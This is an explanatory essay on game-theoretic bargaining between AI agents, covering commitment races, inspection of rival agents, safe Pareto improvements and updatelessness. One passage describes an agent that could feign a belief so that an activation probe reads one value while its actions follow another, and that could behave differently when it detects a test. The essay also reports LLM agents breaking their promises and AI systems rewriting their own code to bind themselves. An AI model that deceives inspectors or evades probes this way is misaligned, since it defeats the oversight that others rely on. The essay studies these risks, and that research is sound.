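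The error can also lower profit elsewhere, which offsets some of these small gains. If firm 1 also sells in a town without a rival, where a bias of b lowers its profit by b²/4, its greatest possible gain at a detection rate of one half falls from 0.33 to 0.16.

The calculation assumes that a small error is as easy to notice as a large one, which favors small errors. Suppose instead that the chance of detection rises by 20 percentage points for each unit of bias. Biases below about 3.3 then lower firm 1's profit, and larger ones raise it. Training that changes an agent in small steps would reach the unprofitable biases first and reverse them. Small errors raise profit only if the chance of detection rises by more than about 25 percentage points per unit.

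A mistake could still raise profits noticeably once many agents share it. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) assumes that players who cannot see an opponent's preferences at least know how common each kind is. If every firm in firm 1's position had the same bias, rivals would expect it even without detecting it. When the chance of detection is one in ten, the stable bias is still about 0.21, but each biased firm earns 16.27. An accurate newcomer would earn 16.26, because rivals would usually treat it like the rest. The shared error therefore raises each firm's profit by 0.27, but a firm that corrected it alone would lose only 0.01.

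### What a counterpart would have to inspect

What a rival can inspect determines how often it notices errors and which ones it notices. Statements are the easiest evidence to read and to fake, so a rival that relies on them rewards bluffing. A record of firm 1's past output is better evidence, because producing 6 units just for show costs money. But the record does not reveal why firm 1 makes 6 units, so a rival that relies on it equally rewards a mistaken agent, an agent that likes high sales, and an agent ordered to produce a lot.

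An accurate probe of an agent's activations could distinguish a real overestimate from a claimed one, but the rival must also know that the agent will act on the estimate. Suppose the rival finds an estimate of 15 inside firm 1's agent but thinks the agent will act on it only with probability r, and will otherwise act as if demand were 12. The rival then makes 4 − r units. If firm 1's agent does act on the estimate, and predicts the rival's output correctly, firm 1 earns (11 + r)(5 + r)/4. This is 18 when the rival is certain and about 15.8 when r is one half. The overestimate raises firm 1's profit only if r is above about 0.54.

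Training that continued while the rival was using the probe would reward anything that produced the right reading. An agent might come to represent demand as 15 in the part of its network that the probe reads and as 12 in the part that determines its choice. The first value would be a feigned belief, and at r = 1 the agent would earn 20.25, as much as the mimics described earlier.

A rival with the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could test whether the estimate affects the agent's output by changing it. The rival would also need to know that the agent is using those weights and what instructions it will receive. Developers have strong reasons not to share the weights, because a rival could use them to work out the lowest price the agent would accept or to run its own copy of the agent.

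Running a copy of the agent is more direct. The rival puts the copy in firm 1's position with the same instructions and watches what it does, without having to know what it believes. This exposes a bluffing agent unless the agent can tell a test from the real market, in which case it might produce 6 units in the test and 4.5 in the market. If the agent can't tell them apart and the copy produces 6 units, the rival learns that firm 1 will too. Firm 1 then earns 18, whether the agent produces 6 units because of a false belief, a taste for sales or an order.

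A rival that could trace how an overestimate leads to an output of 6 units could also verify a plain commitment to that output. The false belief would then be unnecessary, since the commitment, unlike the belief, does not affect firm 1's other decisions. Cruder inspection tends to reward bluffs. A false belief is the best device only if the rival can read the estimate and knows that the agent acts on it, but cannot verify an instruction or preference that would have the same effect.

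Inspection could push agents toward false beliefs if a rival inspecting an agent trusted its weights but not its instructions. A developer can replace an instruction seconds after the inspection, while retraining the agent to change an estimate takes longer. But a developer could also train a preference for high output into the weights, and it would be just as hard to remove. The developer might also cancel a mistaken estimate with an instruction, such as to subtract 3 from every demand forecast, so the rival would have to check the instructions anyway.

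### When the inspection is noisy

Inspection will also produce wrong readings. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose firm 1 chooses its output first, and its rival sees a reading of it that is right 99 times in 100. If the rival is certain that firm 1 will make 6 units, it will dismiss any other reading as an error and make 3 units regardless. But then firm 1 would do better to make 4.5 units, so making 6 cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both to make 4 units, as if the rival had seen nothing.

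This argument assumes that each firm's choice is predictable. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players choose partly at random, whose outcome is close to the first mover's preferred one when the noise is small. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found that, except for special payoffs, games with any number of players have at least one noise-free outcome that stays approximately the same under slight noise.

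Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested both views in Berlin with students playing for money. The table gives the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower makes less | Follower makes the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes more** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader makes the usual amount** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should produce more than the usual amount, which earns it 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, the leader earns more by producing the usual amount whatever the follower does, so both produce the usual amount and the leader earns 3.20.

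Now suppose the reading is wrong one time in ten. In van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, the leader makes more nine times out of ten. When the reading shows the usual amount, it is equally likely to be correct or an error, so the follower is indifferent and makes less 37.5 per cent of the time. When the reading shows more, the follower always makes less. The leader averages 4.60, only 0.20 less than it would without the noise.

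The students ended up close to this outcome. Each leader met a new follower in every round. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders made more in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a separate session of ten rounds it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly believed the reading, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. When the reading showed that the leader had made more, followers made the usual amount in only 16 of 212 cases.

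Programs that learn from payoffs may behave differently over longer periods. Schlag and Oechsler (1997), in *Loss of Commitment?*, applied several models of learning and evolution to Bagwell's example. The leader always kept its advantage in only one of them, in which players keep moving toward the best response to current play. In all the others the leader could lose its advantage, and in typical cases it always did, even when the noise was tiny. This is probably because followers gain by ignoring the reading once nearly every leader produces more. With Huck and Müller's payoffs and 10 per cent noise, a follower who always produces less then gets 2.40, while one who acts on the reading averages 2.24. As followers come to ignore the reading, leaders can earn 6.40 by producing the usual amount, and the advantage of moving first disappears. Ten rounds may have been too few for this to happen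 among the students.

Costly inspection has a similar effect. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that when observing the leader costs the follower even a little, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower that is sure what it will find has no reason to pay to look. The leader regains its advantage if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds that the leader can keep its advantage when the follower chooses how precise an observation to buy, as long as the players choose partly at random. These results concern choices of action, and they suggest that inspection supports commitments less reliably than models of perfect observation imply.

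A firm that sincerely overrates demand avoids part of Bagwell's problem. His leader can gain by cutting its output from 6 units to 4.5 when its rival has stopped paying attention, but the mistaken firm prefers to produce 6. Noise can still hurt the mistaken firm, because its rival has to judge whether a reading is a false alarm. Suppose that one firm in a hundred overrates demand by 3, and that a probe flags all of these firms but also one in ten accurate ones. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged firms are mistaken, so the rival cuts its output only from 4 units to about 3.9, and the mistaken firm earns 14.1 instead of the 16 it would earn with accurate beliefs. The mistake would raise its profit only if the probe flagged fewer than about one accurate firm in 120.

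## Commitment races between AI agents

Checking another agent's commitments takes time, and an agent that waits to do so may find that it can only give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it looks. If both do so, their commitments can clash, as when both drivers in Chicken lock their steering. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems might get caught in races to commit first.

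### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. If Ben has locked his steering to intimidate Ada, a consequentialist Ada disregards why he did it and yields, because yielding now gets her 1 and holding gets her 0.

Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In everyday life that worry is usually enough to make them resist, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect to lose it again tomorrow. But when the stakes are high, or the agents expect few further dealings, reputation may matter too little to stop them giving in, and whoever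 commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

In a commitment race, being first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If Ben binds himself at eleven and Ada binds herself at noon without having heard about it, his commitment has no influence on hers. Both would gain if both learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing early, while it still knows little.

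In Kokotajlo's example of how a commitment race could end badly, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One system counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Both rules are standard, and they can give very different results. Suppose the two systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, but the second has no use for more than 50 (an original example). The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get, here two thirds, so the first gets 66.7 and the second gets 33.3. If each is committed to the rule that favours it, they demand 116.7 units between them, and each thinks the other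 is demanding more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the motive to commit early pushes them to act before they have thought the matter through. He also thinks AI systems are more exposed to the problem than people are. A program can bind itself permanently by changing its own code, others may be able to check that it has done so, and it may be harder to retaliate against. He calls his claims "weakly held" and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

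People may also hand decisions to AI agents to make their commitments credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, and that incompatible commitments could then lead to a race or open conflict.

A promise from a current language model is not a commitment in this sense. *When Agents Lie* (2026) records how often agents broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Llama agents broke 98 per cent of them, GPT agents 97 per cent and Claude agents 27 per cent. In a game about overusing a common resource, Llama agents broke 10 per cent, GPT agents 74 per cent and Claude agents 54 per cent. Nobody has much reason to yield to such promises, so a race between these agents would need something outside the model to enforce their promises, such as locked instructions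 or a smart contract.

### A race in Chicken

The following example is an original calculation using the payoffs from the first section. It has three steps:

1. Each driver decides whether to bind herself to hold, without seeing what the other decides.
2. Both then see who is bound.
3. An unbound driver who meets a bound one yields. Two unbound drivers each hold half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, and expect 2 each.

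Zhu and colleagues trace games of this form, in which agents first commit and then act, to a 2009 paper by Renou. The table gives the drivers' expected payoffs, with Ada's first.

| | Ben binds | Ben does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada binds** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Ada does not bind** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is Chicken again, with binding in place of holding. It has an equilibrium in which only Ada binds and another in which only Ben does, but if nothing distinguishes the two drivers, neither knows who should give way. Suppose instead that each binds with probability q. Ada expects 4(1 − q) if she binds and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q if she does not. These are equal when q is 2/3.

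Each driver then expects a payoff of 4/3, compared with 2 if neither could bind. Both bind in 4/9 of meetings and crash. Neither binds in 1/9 of meetings, and a quarter of those also end in a crash. Crashes therefore occur in 17/36 of meetings, or about 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without the devices. Either driver would benefit from a device if the other had none, but both are worse off when both have one.

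Drivers are more careful when a crash does more damage. If a crash leaves each driver with −10 instead of 0, each binds only about one time in ten. The race is then milder, but it still lowers each driver's expected payoff from 2.83 to 2.66 and raises crashes from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of meetings.

### Looking before binding, and thinking before binding

Suppose Ada can secretly find out whether Ben has bound himself before she decides whether to bind. If he has, she stays unbound and gets 1. If he hasn't, she binds and gets 4. He binds two times in three, so she expects 2, compared with 4/3 if she doesn't look. As in the first section, looking secretly can't make her worse off.

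If Ben knows that Ada will look, however, he always binds, because she will then yield and he will get 4. If he didn't bind, she would, and he would get 1. So Ada gets 1, less than the 4/3 she would expect if he knew that she could not look. As before, Ben always binds once he thinks there is more than one chance in four that she will look.

If Ada knows enough about Ben to predict that he will commit himself, she is in the same position as if she had seen him do it. If Ben expects her to predict this and adapt, he has good reason to commit. Ada may therefore do better to be the kind of agent that does not think about what Ben will do, provided he knows this about her.

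This is why Kokotajlo considers the problem worst for agents that can follow one another's reasoning. They can't bluff, and they are under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further. An agent could respond by becoming updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Kokotajlo compares this to making a whole set of commitments at once.

An agent that avoids thinking about the other side also doesn't learn what the other side wants and considers fair, which it needs to know to choose a demand the other can accept. Kokotajlo later suggested a compromise in which an AI system could keep learning about the world in general but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a bargaining strategy that was safe to adopt. This requires the system to know which thoughts to avoid before it has them, and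 general reasoning about bargaining can easily turn into a prediction of what a particular rival will do.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. He gives the example of two people dividing $10, where one insists on $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. In the other person's place, Yudkowsky would consider $5 fair and accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then expect slightly less than the $5 they could have had by asking for a fair share. Committing earlier doesn't help, because the probability depends only on the size of the demand.

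The same policy would stop the race in Chicken. If Ada yields to a bound driver slightly less than half the time, Ben expects less than 2 from binding, and he can get 2 by staying unbound. If every driver follows this policy and everyone knows it, nobody binds. But if Ada meets a bound driver, she expects only about 0.5 from following the policy, instead of the 1 she would get by yielding. She must be willing to take that loss, so she is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense.

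Kokotajlo agrees that agents who reason like this would probably handle such cases well, but he is less sure that the systems people actually build will do so. Experts usually say that a rational agent gives its best response to whatever it faces, and a system might pick up this habit from its designers or surroundings before it is sophisticated enough to reconsider. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, objects that Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, and that nobody knows how to turn this into a general rule.

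Kokotajlo also doubts that a simple rule exists. He suspects that people, who have learned norms of fairness from one another over generations, may do better in a world of many different agents than any tidy decision theory would. He still expects AI systems to get along at least as well as people do, partly because an agent has no incentive to commit to an aggressive demand if many of the agents it will meet won't give in. In the Chicken race, a driver gains nothing by binding itself once at least half of the unbound drivers would hold their course against a bound one.

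Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, thinks refusal is less reliable than this suggests. An agent that refuses unfair demands hopes that others will see its policy and ask for less. But the others can also reason that they will lose bargaining power if they lower their demands to avoid conflict. They may then commit to high demands whatever anyone else does, and two agents that each expected the other to adapt will fight. This objection is strong where agents commit without seeing each other's policies, because a policy of refusal deters only those who learn of it in time.

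DiGiovanni also argues that skill at other problems doesn't carry over to this one. A system can become very good at working alone, or at getting groups to contribute to a common cause, without facing a situation in which thinking longer makes it worse off. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says he still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing. Nobody has tested the claim about skill directly. The bargaining experiments described earlier give it some support, because the models could identify the other side's priorities but still used that information poorly.

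### Deciding slowly and demanding little

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes that agents have to hurry. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to the post, an agent's main deadline is the moment it reads the other side's commitment, so it can avoid looking until it has decided what to demand, however long that takes. Each side would then choose a demand close to an equal split, with a limited punishment in case the demands overlap.

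Suppose that both sides demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each has committed to destroy anything the other gets above 49 per cent, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment reduces the other side's share and so triggers a little more punishment in return, but the process settles with 47 per cent each. The extra half point discourages greed. Without it, demanding 70 per cent would carry no risk, because a greedy side would get 70 from a timid partner and still get 49 from anyone else.

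The loss grows quickly with the size of the overlap. If both sides demanded 60 per cent under the same kind of rule, each would get 20 per cent, and if both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. (These figures are an original calculation.) The scheme therefore works only if both sides have nearly the same idea of a fair split, and the example with the two bargaining solutions gives some reason to doubt that they would.

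The author qualified the claim within days. The first note put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because it assumes that neither side will accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later the author described a more serious flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to yield to any opponent that committed to an ultimatum before it could know of the exception. This would help the agent against such opponents without encouraging ultimatums, because anyone who issued one on account of the exception would not qualify for it. But if agents generally adopt the exception, those that commit early and in ignorance win after all, and the race returns. The author concluded that the problem may remain serious, but that the scheme might still keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

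### Delaying the moment when a commitment binds

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. Each could reduce the risk of conflict by promising to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but it may prefer to leave its commitment unconditional because a system known to withdraw invites high demands.

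A protocol called Boomerang tries to solve this by controlling who may withdraw and when. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, which records the time of each one. It has three main rules:

1. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other's commitment becomes final earlier.

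Suppose the period is one minute, and Ada and Ben both commit to hold, but Ada registers one second earlier. Ben can submit "withdraw if Ada keeps hers", but the rules don't allow Ada to submit the same thing about Ben. She keeps her commitment, his lapses, and he yields. Decisions are sealed because agents that could announce them early would race to announce first. The agents still race to register, so being fast remains an advantage, but the slower agent now gets 1 instead of crashing.

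Although the protocol gives both agents a clear expectation about who should yield, Ben could still commit to hold unconditionally and hope that Ada backs down. He might do this to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also defeat the sealing by revealing its decision through a trusted intermediary. Adoption is the hardest part, because the protocol works only if agents can't easily make binding commitments elsewhere.

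### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Another approach leaves the agents' demands alone and reduces the damage when those demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents negotiate that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have negotiated without it. For instance, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory might agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. In the earlier crisis example, where the armies are equal and war lowers each side's payoff by 10, the lottery would raise each country's expected payoff from 40 to 50. The countries would only have to agree on the odds, not on a fair division. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

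A related idea is the surrogate goal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. For example, a firm that fears threats against its data could build an AI negotiator that cares about protecting the data, but cares very slightly more about keeping a particular worthless lamp switched on. An extortionist then does best to threaten the lamp, and the negotiator concedes exactly as often as it would have over the data. If the talks fail, the extortionist switches off the lamp and the firm keeps its data.

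*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the approach to programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting in one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each assistant could instead submit a program that makes the same demand but accepts the third slot if the demands clash and the other program will accept it too.

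The programs might disagree about which fallback to use, which would reproduce the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program accept a whole set of fallbacks. They prove that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, players will always be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, what a player would get by giving in completely, so offering it gives the other side little reason to refuse a deal. The main assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

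In Chicken the guarantee is also 1. Suppose two bound drivers who meet can both pull over and each give up 2 of the 3 they would then get. The table shows what this does to the race, with a smaller fallback of 0.5 for comparison. (It is an original calculation.)

| Payoff to each driver when both are bound | Payoff if drivers still bind 2/3 of the time | How often drivers bind once they expect the fallback | Payoff then |
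|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a crash) | 1.33 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 100% | 1.00 |

If the drivers commit as often as they did before, the fallback helps both of them. But the fallback also makes committing more attractive, because the outcome is less bad if both commit. If the drivers take this into account, a better fallback leaves them worse off. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares strategies for given beliefs about the other player, and those beliefs can change once fallbacks are common.

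DiGiovanni's agenda recognises this risk and considers two conditions for avoiding it. The first requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Drivers who bind before seeing each other meet this condition automatically, yet they still bind more often in the table. The second, stricter condition requires an agent to make the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part. This would keep the binding rate at 67 per cent. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary, but in this example the arrangement produces a loss rather than an improvement unless the drivers meet it.

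A more thorough method is to improve every outcome in proportion, so that nobody's incentives change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this for a version of Chicken with a worse crash and an extra option. The second player can concede entirely, giving the first player 8 and himself 0. He would never choose this without an agreement, but it produces more in total than any other outcome. The players agree to each choose one of two symbols, which stand for holding and yielding, and then carry out the actions and payment assigned to that pair of symbols.

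| Original outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First holds, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second holds | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same choice as before on a different scale. In the mixed equilibrium, each still holds one time in six, but expects 3.83 under the agreement instead of 2.67. They can sign it even if each is sure that the other would have yielded, although that disagreement would prevent them from settling on any single outcome.

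This doesn't work for the Chicken game in the first section. The total payoff is already largest when both drivers yield, so payments between them can't improve that outcome, and any rescaling that leaves it unchanged would lower some other payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players could often get around this by selling an outsider a contract that pays according to the symbols they choose. Such contracts make an improvement possible in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, but they require an outsider who will honour the contract and whom the players can't cheat.

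These arrangements must be in place before the agents make commitments incompatible with them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for versions that rely only on commitments others can verify afterwards, which would make them easier to adopt. DiGiovanni worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might accidentally rule out such arrangements. For example, a blanket ban on an AI changing its own goals would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. He proposes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to start.

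## Updatelessness as a response to commitment races

The agents in Kokotajlo's race give way as soon as they learn that a rival has committed. An updateless agent need not give way, because it follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even when another action looks better afterwards. Some people therefore expect that sufficiently advanced AI systems will become updateless and avoid commitment races. Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, heard this so often that he wrote a reply in 2024 explaining why he doubts it.

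### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example is the counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks Ada for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays her $1,000, but only if she would have handed over the $100 on heads. He can predict what she would have done, perhaps because she is a program and he has a copy.

Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses Ada $100, so an agent that acts on its current beliefs refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth an expected (1,000 − 100)/2, or $450, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Anyone offered the chance to commit to paying would therefore have taken it. An updateless agent pays even without having made that commitment. With these sums, paying is the better policy if the stranger predicts correctly more than 55 per cent of the time.

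When Ada pays, she has seen the coin and knows that her $100 will buy nothing, so she is neither ignorant nor acting on a false belief. She still pays because this knowledge doesn't change her policy.

An updateless agent still uses information when using it looked best beforehand. When Ada faced a boulder, her best policy was to look, then hold if the road was clear and yield if it was blocked, and an updateless Ada follows that policy. She behaves differently from an agent who updates only when someone else reacts to her policy. Suppose Ben drives first, Ada sees his move, and he can predict how she will respond.

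| Ada's policy | Ben's best choice | Ada gets |
|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of what Ben does | Hold | 1 |
| Always yield | Hold | 1 |
| Do the same as Ben | Yield | 3 |
| Always hold | Yield | 4 |

Ada's best response is always to do the opposite of what she sees Ben do, and this gets her 1. An updateless Ada always holds, so Ben yields. She acts like the Ada who thought her car would survive a crash, but she knows that a crash would get her 0.

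Like a binding device, the policy helps her only if Ben can predict it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* mentions that an agent that spends an enormous amount of computation on choosing its policy may end up with one that others can't work out, and that therefore doesn't influence them.

### Why neither driver would need to race

If both drivers yield less than half the time to a rival who has committed to not yielding, neither gains by committing, as in Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races. An updateless driver can keep to this policy even after seeing that the other has committed, when yielding would give it a better outcome.

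Neither driver then needs to avoid information. Ada was worse off when Ben knew she would look, because he could count on her to give way to whatever she saw. Now he can't, so she can look, and think about him for as long as she likes. Yudkowsky describes an updateless agent's learning as reacting to news the way its past self would have wanted. He concludes that such an agent should never have to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it for having learned, and he thinks anyone who did so would end up worse off.

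### Two updateless drivers

Soto's main objection is that a policy is only as good as the prior used to choose it (the probabilities the agent assigned before its observations). The argument that updatelessness could end the race depends on Ben reacting to Ada's policy. If Ada is updateless, she has to judge how likely that is from her prior, which may be wrong.

Suppose each driver must choose one of two policies before learning anything about the other (an original example, with the payoffs of the race):

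- A driver who stands firm holds whatever the other does.
- A driver who is flexible yields to a firm driver, and holds half the time against another flexible one.

If Ada thinks Ben will be flexible with probability r, standing firm is worth 4r to her and being flexible is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. She therefore stands firm if r is more than a third, and Ben reasons the same way about her. In the table, Ada's payoff comes first.

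| Chance each gives to the other being flexible | What they expect | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 3.6, 3.6 | 0, 0 |
| 90%, 20% | 3.6, 1.2 | 4, 1 |
| 20%, 20% | 1.2, 1.2 | 2, 2 |

In the first row, both drivers stand firm and crash, though they may have discovered each other's policies long before they met. A driver who acted on that discovery would yield and get a payoff of 1, but these two stand firm because a one-in-ten risk of a crash had looked worth taking before they learned this. Leaders who go to war without a common prior can at least learn from the fighting and settle, whereas updateless drivers can crash even with full information.

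Soto admits that nobody knows how common such priors are, but thinks most reasoning about other agents is probably safe. The danger is greatest for a system that notices the race early, while it still has odd opinions about how others behave. Kokotajlo recalls in *The Commitment Races problem* that he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

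Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way to cooperate. Soto accepts that they will probably do many things that look impossible to people, but points out that some tasks get harder as the agent improves. A better Go program beats humans more easily but still has difficulty beating a copy of itself. Smarter bargainers will find better ways to coordinate, but also to take slightly more than their share. Soto thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and bargain without falling into races.

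### Deciding what to act on

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, that decision depends on what it has learned. If Ada sees Ben's commitment before deciding which kinds of commitment to respect, he can design one that she will respect. If she decides in advance, she relies on her prior again. Each agent then has a reason to decide before the other does, so the race starts again, this time over rules for handling information.

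Calculating a fact can cause the same trouble as observing one. The stranger could replace the coin with a fact Ada has not calculated, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. If she expects to meet him, she has a reason not to calculate the digit, even if it would be useful elsewhere. Predicting what Ben will do is also a calculation, and it may lead her to a conclusion that she would rather not have acted on. Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the least informed decision, because each wants to settle its policy first and have the other react.

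One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise, in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but always acts on the results of its own calculations. It would never have a reason to stop thinking and would still pay the stranger with the coin. It would lose in the version with pi, which the reader considered acceptable. Soto objected that the line between observing and calculating isn't sharp, and that other agents may not respect it. A rival that ignores its own calculations when they favor giving way could exploit an agent that acts on them. The compromise therefore works well if such rivals are rare, and an agent again has only its prior for judging whether they are.

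### Rewarding fairness in others

Another reader suggested treating the choice of a decision theory as a move in the game. If Ada chooses one that always yields to a bound driver, Ben's best reply is to bind himself and make sure she knows. She should instead choose one under which he does best by being fair. Her program would work in two steps:

1. It looks for a joint plan that it considers best for both drivers, and carries out its part if Ben's program will do the same.
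2. Otherwise, it holds Ben's expected payoff slightly below what the plan would have given him, and within that limit does as well as it can for Ada.

In Chicken, the plan would be for both to yield and get 3 each. If Ben instead commits to not yielding, Ada could yield only 70 per cent of the time. Ben would then expect 2.8, less than he gets under the plan, and Ada would expect 0.7, less than the 1 she could get by always yielding. This gives Ben good reason to choose a program that follows the plan and to make it easy for Ada to read, so neither gains by hiding or by refusing to look.

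Soto agreed that this would often be sensible but questioned whether agents would adopt it. Once Ada knows that Ben will hold, holding can only lower her payoff, so she needs some reason to care about fairness or about how things might have gone. Ben may also have a different idea of a fair plan and punish Ada for following hers.

Soto's more basic reply is that Ada has to think about Ben to choose such a program, and her prior may make that thinking look too risky. If she believes there is a 90 per cent chance that he would give way to her, standing firm is worth 3.6. The fair plan would give her only 3, even if she were certain that he would join it, so she has no reason to consider it. Soto does think that agents would adopt such plans if they felt safe thinking about them or expected enough from them, and he counts this among the more likely ways for advanced systems to coordinate. He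 claims only that no program can guarantee it for every prior.

### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also be wrong because it omits a possibility. For example, an AI system that commits early may never have thought of an attitude to fairness that its counterpart turns out to hold. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of such a possibility.

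In their version of Chicken, Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary opponent swerves if he predicts that she never will, while a "crazy" one never swerves. If the chance of meeting a crazy opponent is c, a policy of never swerving gives Alice −10c on average. A policy of swerving whenever her opponent doesn't gives her −1, because an ordinary opponent would predict it and drive straight. She should therefore never swerve if c is below 0.1.

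Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent might be crazy. She plans never to give way and expects every opponent to swerve. When her opponent doesn't swerve, she realises he might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this discovery and crashes. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, then switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given the two kinds of opponent equal prior probability, never giving way had an expected value of −5, so she swerves and gets −1.

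This differs from ordinary learning. An Alice who acted on what she saw would conclude that her opponent was crazy, because an ordinary one would have swerved against a policy of never giving way, and so she would swerve. Open-minded Alice doesn't count his holding course as evidence. If she thinks her original prior should have put crazy opponents at one in twenty, then never giving way had an expected payoff of −0.5, so she keeps to it and crashes.

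Open-mindedness can also be exploited. If an ordinary opponent knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can hold his course just to make her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could avoid this by revising her policy only when nobody could exploit the revision, but in this game she would then never revise it and would crash into the crazy opponent. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can both follow the policy that its revised prior recommends and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version, which is reasonable because crashing is much worse than being exploited.

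Open-mindedness can correct a prior that leaves out a possibility, but not one that gives a known possibility the wrong weight. The two drivers with 90 per cent priors had each considered that the other might stand firm and thought it unlikely, so open-mindedness would not have prevented the crash. Macé and colleagues think agents should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments if they find better principles for setting priors, but they do not work out how.

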